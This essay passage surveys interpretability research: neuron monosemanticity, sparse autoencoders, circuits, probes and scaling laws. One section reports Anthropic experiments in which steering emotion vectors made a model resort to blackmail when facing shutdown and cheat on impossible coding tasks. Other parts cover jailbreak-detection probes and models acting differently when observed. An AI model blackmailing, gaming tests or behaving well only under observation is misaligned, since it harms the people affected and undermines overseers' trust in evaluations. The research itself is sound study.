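Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the example on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had looked again at images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what one thing the neuron might detect. His answer was a V shape, since a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose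 of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

This is more than a new name for the old list, because nobody would expect pool tables from "cat faces and car fronts". The case also illustrates Kyle Stanford's worry about alternatives that nobody has thought of. For six years people treated the question as closed, although only one possible shared property, sleekness, had been tested and ruled out.

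The two descriptions don't strictly conflict. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Both descriptions fit the images people first looked at. The newer one is better because it covers more cases with one property, and because finding V shapes that the neuron ignores would disprove it.

Cammarata thinks the same mistake was common. *Zoom In* also presented a circuit, which he and Olah had found in 2019, where a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog-detecting neurons and stored there for later use. This was the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

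He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then extends to related things, as a branch puts out smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

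Recursive generalization could explain too much. A long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost any two things, so "it branched" could become an explanation as empty as the dormitive virtue. But Cammarata can test the idea by watching neurons during training. If it is right, each new branch should resemble something the neuron already detects when the branch appears, which superposition does not require. He says he has found this kind of growth everywhere he has looked. Someone who doesn't already favour the idea would still have to judge what counts as a resemblance, preferably before seeing which branches appear.

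Another of Cammarata's examples is more convincing, because he didn't choose the description to fit the awkward cases. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responds mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he now judges 99–100% of those in the new one's last layer easy to interpret. This suggests poor design caused much of the difficulty of interpreting the original, though the evidence for that is indirect because it comes from a different network.

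### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023 he had started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The project then scored how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% were interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

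With a sample of 500, the 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't account for the rise. But the first percentage counts neurons whose activations were predicted well by a short explanation, while the second counts neurons whose responses were judged to have one main theme. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. thezvi warns against reading these results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. Cammarata says the number depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one considers "one thing".

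According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another neuron, such as one for socks, so understanding a neuron in most cases doesn't guarantee that we know everything it does.

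A technical companion appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among the authors, tested descriptions by what people can predict from them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few small groups of neurons. They report that:

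- setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups to 0 raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%;
- a second model that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy;
- if they switched a neuron off and filled in activations guessed from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.

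These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, though, because most neurons fire strongly on very little text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both about passages where it does and about passages where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its picks will be right. The simulation also tests only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and they claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover.

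*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the result about weak activations extends by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The post also notes that Goodfire's figure of 8% leaves out one group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a person tracing how the largest Gemma model handles one word would still have to examine hundreds of thousands of them.

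Whether a neuron has one meaning can also depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", so it is polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

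### Several circuits for one task

Cammarata and his critics disagree about how to describe a neuron. To describe a circuit, we also have to choose which parts belong to it. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one candidate meets the usual standards for a good circuit. They used networks trained on simple logical tasks such as "exclusive or", where the answer should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for them to check every possibility.

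A network I can write down by hand, without any training, would show the problem, so consider one with inputs a and b and four neurons:

- N1 = a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- N2 = b − a, or 0 if that is negative
- N3 = a + b
- N4 = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The network answers yes if N1 + N2 + N3 − 2 × N4 is more than 0.5.

| a, b | N1 + N2 | N3 − 2 × N4 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
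| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If we delete N3 and N4, the network's answers stay the same, so N1 and N2 form a circuit that reproduces its behaviour by checking whether the inputs differ. If we delete N1 and N2 instead, N3 and N4 give the same answers by counting the inputs and subtracting when there are two. The two circuits share no neurons. Of the 15 ways to keep at least one of the four neurons, 6 always give the right answers.

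Méloux and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in trained networks. In one network trained on exclusive or, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and they could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also tried the opposite strategy of starting with an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that carries it out. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of it.

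This resembles the statistical models whose hidden parameters the data can't determine. But with thirst we lacked measurements of the middle link, whereas here we have every measurement and the choice remains open because reproducing the behaviour is too weak a standard. In the network with four neurons, a stricter standard would help. If we ask for everything that contributes to the total, the only correct answer is that the network does the task in two ways and adds the results. The many readings of a single circuit are harder to eliminate, because the same neurons matter in all of them and they differ in what the neurons' values stand for.

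### Different dictionaries and random networks

Autoencoders have a similar problem, because training starts from random numbers and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only about 30% of the roughly 131,000 items in their dictionaries when only the random start differed. Some types of autoencoder were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model have also obtained different results.

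Other researchers trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. Such models have learned nothing, so they contain no learned features. But in many settings, the items these autoencoders found scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of explainability as items from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well.

Each word enters a random network as its own list of numbers, and the random arithmetic scrambles the lists but mostly keeps different words apart. An autoencoder can then find an item that is active whenever a certain word appears. The item's label will be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model does with it. The researchers suggest that the text may already contain more features than the lists have numbers, and that random networks preserve this arrangement or even add to it. They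 also say that some items from trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores don't show which ones.

In 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues ran two tests that bear on this more directly. In the first, they made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew the right answer. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. In the second, they used activations from real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed one part at random values and trained only the rest:

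| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How well people's or models' labels fit the items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random versions were only partly random, since the trained part could adapt to the fixed one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a large set of random directions will also include some that are roughly aligned with any useful one. So the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary dictionaries contain no real features, but it removes most of the support people had drawn from these three scores, because an autoencoder can earn nearly the same scores without learning where the features are.

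### Turning a feature up

Defenders of features reply that researchers can manipulate them as well as label them. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found an item in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recounts. This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, and an item that was merely correlated with talk of the bridge should not have had this effect.

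The experiment is good evidence that the direction can cause talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction, on its own, to represent the bridge, because turning an item up far enough puts the network in a state it might never reach by itself. Nor does it pick out dictionary items as the right units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons, which nobody had to train an autoencoder to find, steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The partly random autoencoders also did as well as ordinary ones at changing facts. (Whether any of this helps people make models safer is a separate question.)

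The other reply is that a useful description doesn't have to be the only one. We can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by its distance and bearing from a port, without having to decide which is the real one. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar answer for circuits, that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network.

The comparison works if we can translate one description into the other, as we can with the ship. Two dictionaries might pass this test if one merely has separate items for "red" and "round" where the other has one item for both. But if one implies that turning down an item will stop a model from mentioning a bridge, and the other implies that it won't, they can't both be right, and researchers should run the experiment.

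Anyone who claims that features are more than useful would need the kind of agreement between independent methods that Perrin found for molecules. Autoencoders that differ only in their random initialisation share about 30% of their items, so the full dictionary of items that an autoencoder learns lacks this support. The shared items have some support, and would have more if neurons, interventions and autoencoders of different designs all gave evidence for them. But even the shared items could result from the penalty that all the autoencoders have in common.

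Everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons. We can't rotate neurons as we can rotate factors, because the arithmetic that replaces negative totals with 0 acts on each neuron separately, and rotating them would change what the network computes. People can still disagree about what a neuron detects, as they did about the one for cats and cars.

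## Do accounts of a model's insides tell us more than tests of its behaviour?

An account of a network's features can be useful even if nobody can show that it is the only correct one. But it takes a lot of work to produce, and there are easier ways to study a model, such as giving it prompts and recording what it writes. The added complexity is justified if the account lets us predict or change something that behavioural tests and simpler methods do not. Skinner thought that attributing thirst to rats did not add to our ability to predict or change their behaviour.

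### Features against a plain probe

The usual rival to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish basketball players from other athletes. She collects names with known answers, records the activations x for each name, and looks for weights w and a constant c that make

w · x + c

positive for basketball players and negative for everyone else. This is a dot product with a single direction. She has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples, and the result doesn't tell her what else the activations contain or how the model uses them.

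In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Google's model Gemma-2-9B. Besides the athletes, the tasks included judging whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. For the autoencoder version, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary items that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on those items alone. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

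If we try many methods and report the best score, some method will look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method that did best on one part of each task's data and tested it on another part. With autoencoders among the options, this procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder, because a short list of meaningful items might help most when the data are poor. They cut the examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half the examples at random. Autoencoders did not improve the average score in any of these conditions.

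A dictionary item labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at telling whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label fitted everything people had seen the item do, but it suggested that the item represented a concept when it may have represented only an English phrase.

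The results also depend on which probes the autoencoders are compared with. When every probe read only the activations at the end of the text, autoencoders beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the autoencoders could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still read only the end. It fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to read the whole text too.

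In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on requests with some jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to drop its restrictions) and tested them on new requests with different jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous text into capital letters.

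A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new kinds of request. No single dictionary item could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 items could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new requests. The team had expected a short list of meaningful items to carry over better. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's copy of the activations also scored about 0.05 lower on the new requests than one that used the originals, so the copy had lost relevant information. The team decided to put less effort into autoencoders but did not abandon them.

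The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before they trained the linear probes, so the probes benefited from the autoencoders too. They suspect that they could have found the flaws without autoencoders, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in another dataset using both an autoencoder and an ordinary probe. The machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, and the researchers could also see this by checking what activated the probe most.

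They also found a case where the autoencoder kept some advantage. A dictionary item that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and those labels often seemed wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. On these disputed sentences, the item matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the item must have done worse than the probe on the rest.

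### What does a failed comparison show?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments test whether a classifier does better when it may use only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right features. He saw no strong reason to expect the classifier to do better, and said that even a perfect list of a model's features might not help a probe to generalise. The DeepMind team answered that people want to detect things like harmful intent, so it counts against a method if it misses harmful intent that a simple probe can find.

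Both points seem right, but they concern different claims. The team showed that its autoencoders were a poor tool for this job, but couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had missed a concept the model uses or the model has no single concept that matches "harmful intent" as people label it. In the discussion that Marks joined, another reader suggested the model might have a slightly different concept. A dictionary item for that concept would match people's labels less well but might better predict which requests the model refuses. Someone who wants to explain the model should therefore compare how well the methods predict refusals.

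The comparisons also don't test internal methods against behavioural ones, because a linear probe reads activations too. The probe's success at detecting harmful requests shows that reading activations can be useful even without explaining them.

Marks thinks that internal explanations are most valuable where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe needs. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to every question that people can check. It may be giving the answer that is true or the answer that people will think is true. These differ only on questions where people are wrong, and nobody knows how to label the answers to those questions, so labelled examples can't show which the model is doing. Someone who could identify the two processes inside the model could tell which one it was using.

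Marks's evidence that this can be done comes from a smaller problem. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied on gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. They found the dictionary items that seemed to concern gender and switched them off, without needing any examples in which that correlation was broken. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the method will work on harder ones. A critic in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, because people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

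### Turning up desperation

The best recent case for looking inside a model comes from Anthropic, and the method was hardly more complicated than a probe. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and averaged them for each emotion. From each average they subtracted the average over all the emotions, and they removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text. They called the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector. They stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

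The researchers then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

These correlations might not have been causal, like the barometer's with the storm, so the researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities, and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities start with equal ratings, raising one by 212 points means that the model chooses it about 77% of the time instead of 50%, and lowering it by 303 means that the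 model chooses it about 15% of the time. Across the 35 vectors they tested, the correlations measured beforehand predicted each vector's effect well (r = 0.85).

In a second experiment, the model played an assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. The researchers added or subtracted vectors with a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations, and counted how often the model resorted to blackmail:

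| Change to the activations | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Adding any vector at this strength might have disrupted the model's usual behaviour, so the effects of other vectors matter. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail rarer, so neither disruption alone nor a negative mood was enough to cause it. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it less common because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of bargaining. Reducing "nervous" made the model blackmail more often and show few moral reservations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic used an early, unreleased version of the model and that the released one rarely behaves this way, so the percentages don't show how often users will encounter such behaviour.

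The third experiment used seven programming tasks that have no honest solution. The model can report this, or it can cheat by writing code that passes the tests without doing what they are meant to check. As Sofroniew and colleagues raised the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

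A behavioural tester could have found part of this without vectors, by writing one prompt in which the assistant's situation is hopeless and another in which it isn't, then counting the cases of blackmail under each. But she would have changed the situation as well as the model's response to it. The vector changed the model's behaviour while the prompt stayed the same, much as a drug that makes rats thirsty separates the effect of thirst from the effect of hours without water.

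The programming tasks show that the same conduct can have different inner causes, and that someone who read everything the model wrote could still miss one of them. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's reasoning filled with capital letters and it openly called what it was doing cheating. When they increased "desperate", it cheated in an orderly tone with no visible sign of emotion.

The vector's usefulness as a warning is less clear. In one run without any intervention, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after it cheated successfully. To rely on the vector as a warning, we would also need to know how often its activation rises in runs where the model goes on to behave well.

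The vector's name is also a hypothesis. The vector makes words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it might represent urgency rather than despair. Researchers could test this with situations that are urgent but not hopeless, such as a race that the model is winning.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Researchers have also tried to find out whether models have beliefs. One of the best-known experiments used a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, but its moves alone didn't show whether it had picked up patterns in the lists or was keeping track of the discs.

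The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the results depended heavily on how people described the discs. Classifying each disc as black or white gave very different results from classifying it as the current player's or the opponent's.

We can see why from a small calculation. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black exactly when s × t is 1:

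| s | t | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |

Suppose the network stores s and t. A linear probe for "mine or yours" only has to read s. A linear probe for "black or white" needs numbers a, b and c that make as + bt + c positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. No such numbers exist, because the values in the first two rows add up to 2c, which must be positive, and the values in the last two also add up to 2c, which must be negative. A researcher who thought only in terms of black and white would conclude that the network has no simple record of the board, even though it has one in terms of "mine or yours".

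Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may read their own concepts into a network. The warning is fair, but the case also shows that activations can count against a description. Anyone watching the game would naturally describe the board in terms of "black or white", and the linear probe did not simply confirm that description.

### Looking for truth

A model that has beliefs should treat some statements as true and others as false, so researchers have looked for a direction in its activations that separates the two. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that distinguished true from false statements well when the sentences were affirmative. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that it failed on sentences containing "not".

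Lennart Bürger and colleagues later proposed that models have two directions for truth. Along the first, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. Along the second, the sides swap if the sentence is negative. Suppose that the first direction adds 1 to a probe's reading for a true statement and subtracts 1 for a false one, and that the second adds or subtracts 1.5 (these numbers are invented):

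| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negative ones incorrectly. Testing it only on affirmative sentences would never reveal this error, because the two directions always agree on them. The probe has learned, roughly, to detect whether Paris and France go together rather than whether the sentence is true.

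Later work has answered part of this objection. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that sufficiently large models have a direction for truth in their activations that carries over from one set of statements to another, and that changing the activations along this direction can make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede still object that "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same sentences in any list that researchers are likely to write, so a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect expert belief.

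They add that even a perfect probe for truth might not detect belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance in a model, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede think that probes are far too coarse for this.

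That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If belief and acceptance differ in how they change across situations, a researcher needs to study many situations, but she can record the model's activations in each as easily as its answers. The lawyer says the same thing in court whether or not she believes it, so her statements there are less informative about her belief than a record of her internal states would be.

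### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede propose that research begin with what models do across a wide range of conversations, varying the prompts, the tools available and how much has already been said. They cite a 2025 study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the topic, many of their answers changed, and so did their choices. The finding is useful to anyone who deploys a model for long conversations, and it holds whether or not models have beliefs.

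They also borrow an argument from neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that prey disturb a small part of the field, and that their whole-body signals resemble those of other fish. When the biologists tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. They could already measure nerve cells well, but hadn't known which signals to try.

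The fish example supports the claim that behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms. It doesn't support doing without the mechanism, since the biologists eventually found one, the filter. Friedman and Duede mostly make the weaker claim. They accept that work on mechanisms may produce important results, but think these will be neither the whole story nor the largest part of it.

The argument for looking inside a model is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that success at a task doesn't reveal which of many possible algorithms a model uses. For example, a program that has memorised every sum up to 100 and one that can carry digits give the same answers up to 100. But Williams and colleagues think it misleading to treat behaviour and mechanism as opposites. A tester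 can tell the two programs apart by asking for 347 + 586, without looking inside either, and researchers who look inside usually judge what a component does by changing it and watching the output.

Such a test works only if someone thinks of it and the model responds to it as it would to a real request. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. If that is why it behaves well in tests, more tests of the same kind will make it look safer without showing how it behaves elsewhere. They also accept that behaviour in one setting need not carry over to another, and regard the resulting slow progress as proper caution. That is sensible for someone who can wait, but a look inside the model could help someone who has to decide now whether to use it in an untested setting, and who is therefore in the position of the person with the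 gearbox and the switch that nobody has thrown.

Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people predict and change what the network does, for a given purpose. By that standard, the emotion vectors work well for changing a model's behaviour, but the autoencoders did badly at detecting harmful requests.

### Laws without parts

We can use the gas law without tracing individual molecules, and some researchers hope to understand neural networks in a similar way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge, and call it "learning mechanics". It would describe how training proceeds and predict averages and totals, such as a network's overall error, instead of describing what each neuron does. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as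 large as the world.

Scaling laws are their most familiar example. As networks grow, their error often falls along a simple curve, such as

error = E + a / N^k

where N is the number of weights, and E, a and k are constants that researchers fit to smaller networks. If k were 0.1, doubling N would reduce the part of the error above E by about 7%, and halving that part would take a network about 1,000 times as large. Companies use such laws to decide how to spend their computing budgets before they train a large model. No list of features would tell them this.

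So far, no known mechanism explains this regularity, and the Phillips curve shows that such regularities can break down. Simon and colleagues hold that the theory should eventually derive its laws from the rules of training, rather than just fit curves, as physicists derived the gas law from the motion of molecules. They point out that researchers know these rules exactly and can record every weight at every step, so the difficulty is that the process is complicated, not that any of it is hidden.

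Even a complete theory of this kind would leave many questions about particular models unanswered. We can't use a law about average error to predict whether a model will blackmail someone, just as we can't use the gas law to locate a given molecule. Simon and colleagues accept limits like this, and describe their project as the physics of deep learning and the study of mechanisms inside networks as its biology.

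Researchers hope that a theory of how networks learn will give the study of their features firmer foundations. Such a theory might predict, from the training data and the rules of training, which features a network should learn and whether they should share neurons. An autoencoder's penalty can't influence a prediction made before the autoencoder is trained, so if the autoencoder's results matched the prediction, researchers would have a much better reason to think that the features belong to the network.
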